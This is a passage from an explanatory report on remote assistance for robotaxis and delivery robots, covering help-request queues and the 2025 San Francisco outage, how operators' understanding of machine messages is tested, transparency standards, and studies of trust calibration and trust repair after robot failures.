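The senator's office treats these delays as a serious risk, while the companies reply that their vehicles avoid collisions without help. The delay hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for help. Waymo says a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and most of that time is presumably spent waiting for a helper and then for an answer. A round trip from abroad takes only 0.2 seconds longer than one in the United States.

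Delay matters much more when a person drives remotely. If the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 mph (16 km/h) travels 2.2 metres between sending a signal and receiving the response, even if the person reacts instantly. Tesla limits remote driving to rare cases and requires the car to be stationary at the start.

The companies also say that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The NTSB found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote helper, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but it is less able to check the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. When a mistake could hurt somebody, the designer could have a second helper confirm the answer, or keep the car stopped if its own evidence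 conflicts with the answer.

### Old answers and lost connections

A good answer can become dangerous if it arrives late. The helper may approve a path round a parked van just before a cyclist rides into that path. Waymo's letter refers to a video in which a car waits to take a suggested route because it has detected a cyclist. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands. The helper's screen should also show how old the picture is, because a frozen image of an empty road looks like a live one.

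If the connection fails, the vehicle has to act without help. Motional says its vehicles move to or stay in a safe position and stop. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over. Aurora says its lorry would also carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if a helper didn't respond. The helper needs to know which of these is happening. "Connection lost 12 seconds ago. Car 31 is pulling over" is more useful than "Offline", provided the car sent its plan before the signal dropped or always follows the same one.

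### When one helper is no longer enough

Waymo says it has about 70 remote helpers on duty at a time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. All seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo argues that the raw number isn't very informative because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a helper answers. But to judge whether 70 helpers are enough, outsiders would still need to know how many requests are left and how long each one takes.

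An example with assumed rates shows how suddenly a queue can grow. Each delivery robot in a fleet needs help once every 10 hours, at random times, and one helper takes 2 minutes on average to deal with a request. The helper can therefore handle 30 requests an hour, which is what 300 robots would generate. If ρ is the share of the time the helper is busy, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = 2 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

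The formula assumes that handling times vary widely, with many short requests and a few long ones.

| Robots | Helper busy | Average wait | Wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 2 min | 14% |
| 200 | 67% | 4 min | 29% |
| 240 | 80% | 8 min | 49% |
| 270 | 90% | 18 min | 70% |
| 290 | 97% | 58 min | 89% |

Half the robots wait more than 5 minutes for a helper who is busy only 80% of the time, because requests come in bunches and the helper has little free time to catch up. When the helper is busy nearly all the time, the formula overstates the wait, because a stuck robot makes no further requests. This keeps the queue from growing, but only because part of the fleet has stopped working.

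With 240 robots, adding a second helper cuts the average wait from 8 minutes to 23 seconds if both helpers take requests from one queue. If each helper looks after a fixed group of 120 robots, the average wait is 80 seconds, because one helper can be idle while the other has a queue. Waymo and Tesla assign requests through software, and Waymo's helpers return to a common pool after each request. Waymo also matches each request to a helper certified for it, so the pool for difficult requests is smaller than the total pool.

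Clearer requests also shorten the queue. If better explanations cut the average handling time from 2 minutes to 90 seconds, one helper with 240 robots would be busy 60% of the time, and the average wait would fall from 8 minutes to a little over 2.

### When many vehicles ask at once

Queueing formulas like this one assume that robots get stuck independently of one another, but one event can affect many at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a helper to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area.

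A burst of requests, some very long requests, or a shortage of free helpers was more likely to have been the main problem than the total amount of work. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed 30 seconds of a helper's time, 70 helpers could have done the work in 50 minutes. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to tell.

The order of replies also matters. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so a helper might have to free one car before another could move. A system that treats each car separately may send its first replies to cars that are still blocked. Helpers need a map of the whole jam, and a car blocking an ambulance should get the first reply.

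San Francisco's problems continued into 2026. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts had drawn public scrutiny. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that proposed federal standards would, at least in principle, stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

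A company can prepare for such surges by keeping more helpers on call or putting fewer vehicles on the road. Zoox says it monitors how busy its helpers are and can do either, or transfer requests to another centre. After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively.

A helper can also answer identical questions together. If 60 robots ask about dark traffic lights within a minute, one helper who spends 2 minutes on each will need 2 hours. A single reply to the whole group would take 2 minutes, but a mistake in it would affect all 60 robots. The helper could send the answer to three robots first, watch them cross, and then send it to the rest.

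## Testing whether messages are understood and what they do to trust

The people who write a machine's messages already know what the messages mean, so they are poor judges of whether an operator will understand them. They need to test the messages on other people. It makes sense to start with inexpensive tests that eliminate the worst wording, and to finish by examining records from machines in daily use.

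### Five tests, from paper to the field

The figures in the first row come from work on an American standard for safety symbols. The other criteria are suggestions, and a team should tighten them if a misunderstanding could injure someone.

| Test | Measure | Pass criterion | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension outside the task | Share of people who explain the message correctly | At least 85% right, at most 5% dangerously wrong | Whether people act on what they understand |
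| Comprehension in the task | Share who choose the right first action | 59 people out of 59 | Whether busy people notice the message |
| Response under distraction | Share who act correctly within the time budget | At least 95%, and no dangerous actions | How people respond to the first warning in months |
| Long-term use | Change in comprehension, response time and dismissals | No decline beyond a limit set in advance | Responses to hazards too rare to occur in the trial |
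| Field logs | Share of true warnings that operators answer in time | No lower than in the distraction test | What operators thought the message meant |

### What the symbol standards require

The first test can borrow the procedure used to test safety symbols. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014), the part of ISO 9186 on comprehension, has testers show each person one version of a symbol. They also give some context, using a caption or photograph to show where people would see the symbol, but the photograph mustn't give away the meaning.

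Each person then writes an answer to "What do you think this symbol means?" If the symbol calls for action, they also answer "What action should you take in response to this symbol?" People who have no idea write "Don't know". The symbol's score is the percentage of correct answers.

The 2014 edition of ISO 9186 leaves the pass mark to the standards body considering the symbol. An annex to an earlier edition (ISO, 1989) recommended how comprehensible a symbol should be. The 67% that Wogalter and colleagues attribute to an international standard is therefore not a pass mark for every test that follows ISO 9186.

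The American standard is stricter. ANSI's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2017), known as Z535.3, refers to a required score of 85%. *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), a guide written for a redesign of the standard's symbols, gives the draft criteria as 85% correct answers and at most 5% critical confusions. A critical confusion is an answer that could lead to harm, such as mistaking a prohibition for permission. ANSI puts its detailed test procedure in an optional annex. ANSI published a newer edition of the standard in 2022.

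The scores depend on what counts as a correct answer. Under the 1991 protocol, "gears and hand" and "be careful" are too vague to count as correct for a symbol of a hand and gears. A good answer mentions the risk from moving gears and keeping one's hands away. ANSI discourages multiple-choice tests because they limit the answers people can give and so measure comprehension less accurately. In Das's and LeMasurier's studies of robot failures, people picked causes from a list, so their scores may overstate how well helpers would identify causes unaided.

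Some messages may never be understood by 85% of the general public. The 1991 protocol lists radiation, biohazards, radio frequency and lasers, which are unfamiliar to many people and hard to draw. A symbol for "the robot is unsure" probably has the same problem. ISO's remedies are to add text or teach people what the symbol means.

A message can also pass and still be dangerous. Say 60 warehouse workers read "Paused. Will move when the area is clear" on a robot arm. 53 explain it correctly, 4 give vague answers, and 3 think they can safely reach in. With 88% correct answers and 5% critical confusions, the message meets both criteria. The team should still reword it, because 1 worker in 20 might put a hand in the robot's path.

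### How many people to test

A high score from a small group may be luck. If exactly 95% of users understand a message, the chance that n randomly chosen users all understand it is 0.95ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of users understand, the team needs enough people to bring that chance below 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The team must therefore test 59 people and find no errors. With 59, the chance of a perfect result by luck is 4.8%.

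If one of the 59 people misunderstands, the team can claim with only 80% confidence that at least 95% of users understand, or keep the 95% confidence and claim only that at least 92% do. To allow for one error and still claim at least 95% comprehension with 95% confidence, it needs to test 93 people.

| Errors allowed | People needed | Chance of passing if 99% of users understand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
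| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

As the last column shows, an excellent message fails the smallest test almost half the time. The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it tests 59 people but allows itself to test 34 more people after a single error, and passes the message if they make no errors, a message that only 95% of people understand will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Even a well-supported claim that 95% of drivers understand a message may not be good enough. In a fleet with 100,000 drivers, up to 5,000 could misunderstand it. Claiming 99% comprehension would require testing 299 people with no errors.

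All these calculations assume that the people tested are a random sample of the machine's users, but simulator volunteers rarely are. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, studied 30 drivers whose average age was under 25. They screened out people prone to simulator sickness, let the rest practise taking over, and told them to expect requests to do so. A car's owners include older people, people who read the display's language poorly, and people who have never practised a takeover.

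Suppose that 98% of drivers under 65 understand a message but only 80% of older drivers do, and that a fifth of the owners are older. Overall, 94.4% understand it. A test on 59 students could easily produce no errors and fail to reveal the older drivers' difficulty. It is safer to recruit 59 people from each group whose understanding might differ.

### From understanding to action

The second test presents the message while the operator is doing the task. The tester can pause a simulation as the message appears and ask what the machine is doing and what the operator would do next. This matters because people can know the right answer and not use it. In Matsuo and colleagues' experiment, drivers did better on a written test but were hardly more likely to take over without a warning.

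In the third test, the message arrives while the operator is busy with something else. Only the first message is a real surprise, so the team must recruit 59 people to get 59 results. As with takeovers, the team should look at wrong actions and the slowest responses as well as the average response time.

Long-term trials show whether operators get used to a message or forget what it means, but they usually include too few serious hazards to show how people respond to them. If a hazard occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, a trial in which 50 drivers make 100 trips each will produce about 5 hazards. Researchers could add simulated faults at safe moments, but drivers who discover that some warnings are drills may start to ignore warnings.

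Field logs cover far more trips but contain less information about each one. A supervisor who presses "Stop" two seconds after a warning may have understood it, or may press the same button every time. Asking a short question after some warnings, such as "What did the robot need?", would help distinguish these cases.

### Grading transparency for different audiences

Operators can understand every message and still not get the information they need. IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard for transparency in autonomous systems, grades what a system makes available. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from level 0, which means no transparency, to level 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

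| Level | What the user can get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with the general principles and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if this happened?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user and the situation |

The separate scales are useful because the audiences need different things. A delivery robot with a good "Why?" button but no stored data might score well for users and badly for investigators, who arrive after the event and need a record of what the robot detected and decided.

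A high grade under IEEE 7001 doesn't mean that people understand the machine. If the "Why?" button displays "Planner timeout, node 6", the feature exists, but few supervisors will learn anything from it. Level 5 isn't always the right target either, because a driver in heavy traffic may be safer without continuous explanations. A team can use the standard to decide what to provide to each audience, then run comprehension tests to see whether it works.

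### Measuring trust and reliance

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways researchers measure trust. Questionnaires ask people how much they trust a machine. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as whether they give the robot another task. Physiological measures, such as heart rate and eye movements, are hard to interpret because they can change for reasons unrelated to trust.

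Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, but people may report trust they wouldn't act on. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured behaviour instead. After watching a robot try to pick up and place an object, people bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Someone who bets on the robot presumably thinks it has a better than even chance of success, but a single bet doesn't show whether they put that chance at 60% or 99%.

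More trust is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it. A better measure than trust alone compares how often operators rely on the machine when it is right and when it is wrong. In this invented example, three groups of operators each see the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right.

| Display | Relied on when right | Relied on when wrong | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
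| Original | 81 of 90 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 87 | 30 points |
| Friendlier voice | 88 of 90 (98%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 97 | 8 points |
| Specific doubts shown | 85 of 90 (94%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 87 | 74 points |

The friendlier voice would probably get the best questionnaire scores, but operators using it accept 9 of the 10 errors. When the machine shows specific uncertainties, operators catch 8 errors, compared with 4 using the original display. Average reliance would not show this improvement, because total reliance is the same in both cases.

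To measure the gap, an experiment must include enough cases where the machine is wrong. A machine that makes one error in 100 cases would be wrong only once in this test. Researchers usually add errors, but people who see many of them may become more careful than they would be at work.

### Does transparency improve performance?

The broadest evidence comes from a systematic review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir (2022) of 17 experiments on transparency, situation awareness, mental workload and performance. The results generally favour transparency. They were most promising for people who responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it, whose situation awareness and performance tended to improve without added workload. The results varied with the task, the kind of machine, and how well the designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

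Other results are less favourable, especially when time is short. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which people under time pressure trusted a system more, but had worse situation awareness and performance, when it showed its reasoning as well as its plan and expected outcomes. They also cite a 1996 target-recognition study by Entin and Entin, in which the more transparent aid led to the best performance when it was reliable and the worst when it wasn't, a pattern that suggests complacency. Seong and Bisantz (2008) found instead that transparency reduced the harm done by an unreliable aid.

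These findings could be compatible if the extra information helped people detect errors in one study and only made the aid more persuasive in the other. Measuring reliance separately for right and wrong advice would test this.

Taylor and colleagues' own experiment varied how the car gave its information and how accurate it was. A small humanoid robot beside the driver spoke for a simulated car with conditional automation. On one drive the robot explained what was happening and why, all at once, while on the other it said only what was happening and drivers could ask for more. Half of the drivers heard only accurate information, and for the rest about a third of it was wrong.

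| | Accurate information | Partly wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 15 |
| Average takeover time | 1.54 s | 2.45 s |

At 108 km/h, a car travels about 27 metres in the 0.91 seconds of difference (p = 0.037). How the robot gave its explanation did not reliably affect takeover time (p = 0.91). Drivers complied less often with the partly wrong robot when it gave details only on request (p = 0.035), but not when it gave them all at once (p = 0.63). Nine of the 30 never asked for more detail, so a designer shouldn't rely on drivers to request an important fact.

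The experiment supports making messages accurate before making them longer. It provides less evidence about calibrated trust. Drivers knew they could refuse a request, and refusing was safe because the car then avoided the obstacle. Compliance was also high throughout, with only 9 refusals in 240 requests. Every driver received the full explanations first, so practice may have affected the comparison between the two styles.

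### Trust without better results

In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a talking robot. One version of the robot encouraged them and offered help when they seemed stuck, while the other mostly answered questions. The encouraging version scored 67 out of 100 on one trust scale and the other scored 39, but puzzle accuracy was similar, at 66% and 60% (p = 0.47).

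A test based only on questionnaires would miss this. The extra trust may have been partly deserved, though, because the encouraging robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the other. The main analysis included only 24 people and could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Heron and Lau also excluded five sessions in which the robot couldn't understand most of what people said. With those included, the estimated effect on trust fell by about half and might have been zero. Operators will meet such breakdowns in daily use, so a test of a speaking robot should include them.

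Results can also differ between the simulator and the road. In the simulator experiments in Kim's *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (2024), drivers trusted and accepted the automation more when it gave them information during the drive. In Kim's on-road study of a car with several levels of automation, drivers became confused about mode changes. A carmaker that ran only the simulator experiments could have approved its displays without discovering this confusion.

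People can rely on a robot in an emergency even after it has performed badly. In an experiment published in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided participants to a room, but did so badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although they could have left the way they came in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the route they knew.

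Seeing the robot make a mistake had no measurable effect on whether people followed it. All 13 people who had seen the mistake followed the robot, but by the earlier calculation, we can be 95% confident only that at least 79% of similar people would. Some may also have doubted that the fire was real, or assumed that the researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger. Even so, a company can't assume that people will stop relying on a machine after seeing it fail. If the robot knows that its navigation has failed, it should tell people not to follow it.

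### Explanations, apologies and trust repair

An explanation after a failure can improve people's opinion of a robot, but the effect depends on the robot and on what people expected of it. For *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025), Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues showed 415 people two videos. The first showed a robot working well or badly in a restaurant, to set high or low expectations. In the second, the same robot made three mistakes in a museum. Half of the viewers saw it apologize after each mistake and give a cause in one sentence.

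With Furhat, a stationary robot with an expressive projected face, explanations raised people's ratings of how well the robot could perceive and interpret its surroundings. People with low expectations were also more satisfied with the explanations (a median of 3.56 out of 5, against 3.25 for those with high expectations). With Pepper, a mobile robot with a fixed face, explanations made no reliable difference. But Pepper dropped an object, while Furhat's failures all concerned conversation, so the experiment can't establish whether the face or the type of mistake mattered more. Yadollahi and colleagues also didn't test whether people would rely on either robot afterwards.

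Naderi and colleagues measured how thirty people's trust in a four-legged robot changed as it succeeded or failed at delivering or counting bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. People then regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. If trust had fallen from 80 points to 50, a 44% recovery would raise it to about 63.

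Most of the recovery was in ratings of interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. That seems reasonable, because an apology doesn't show that the robot can now count bricks. If the robot is just as likely to fail again, an apology that restores trust in its counts makes that trust less well calibrated.

Successful work can restore trust too. Violette and colleagues showed people a robot failing, failing and then succeeding, or only succeeding. Everyone then saw it succeed twice. These successes restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology, though some kinds of failure did more damage than others. Performance is better evidence than an apology if it tests the part that failed. Ten successful deliveries of foam bricks don't show that a robot can safely lift the heavy crate it dropped.

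After a repair, the robot could tell its operator, "Gripper replaced. Lifted 20 kg in 30 of 30 tests." If nobody has repaired the fault, the message should tell the operator when not to rely on the robot: "Gripper may slip above 10 kg. Use another robot for heavy crates."

### Changing a message that is already in use

Changing the wording, colour, sound or threshold of a tested message can affect whether an operator notices, understands or believes it, so the team should handle any such change as a safety change, even if the software change is tiny. NHTSA asked about the reasons and tests behind Tesla's quieter visibility alert, and a company should be able to answer such questions from its own records.

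The retest can concentrate on what has changed.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Wording | Comprehension, first outside the task and then in it |
| Colour | Noticing under distraction, including by colour-blind operators |
| Sound | Response under distraction in realistic noise, and confusion with other sounds |
| Threshold | Hits, false alarms and timing, then operators' responses over several weeks |

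Take the supervisor from the earlier example who receives 600 obstacle warnings a month, of which 18 are true. The team wants to replace the warning's chime with a silent yellow banner. A change procedure might look like this, with invented results:

1. State the reason and consider other remedies. The chime is a nuisance because 97% of the warnings are false, so a better sensor might solve the problem without making true warnings harder to notice.
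2. Compare the old and new versions under distraction. If 57 of 59 people answer in time with the chime and 44 of 59 with the banner, reject the banner.
3. If a revised version passes, release it at a few sites first and keep the old one ready.
4. Record the version of the message with every warning in the log.
5. Decide beforehand what result would reverse the change.

For the last step, suppose supervisors answered 96% of true warnings in time before the change. If that rate held, they would answer about 4 out of 100 true warnings late, and 9 or more late answers would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The team could restore the old version if the number of late answers reaches 9. But if the rate had actually fallen to 90%, the team would detect the fall only about two-thirds of the time with this rule.

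One site with 18 true warnings a month would also take more than five months to collect 100. Field monitoring is therefore too slow to replace the retest, though pooling several sites would speed it up. A dangerous misunderstanding should trigger a review at once, whatever the count.

Software updates can affect messages even when nobody edits them. Improving obstacle detection, for example, changes how often warnings are true. If a language model writes the explanations, replacing the model may reword all of them at once, so the team should run a fixed set of past failures through the new model and test a sample of the new explanations on operators.

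Operators should learn about a change to a message before they rely on the new version. A supervisor who has spent a year learning that red means a blocked camera may assume a yellow banner means something less serious.
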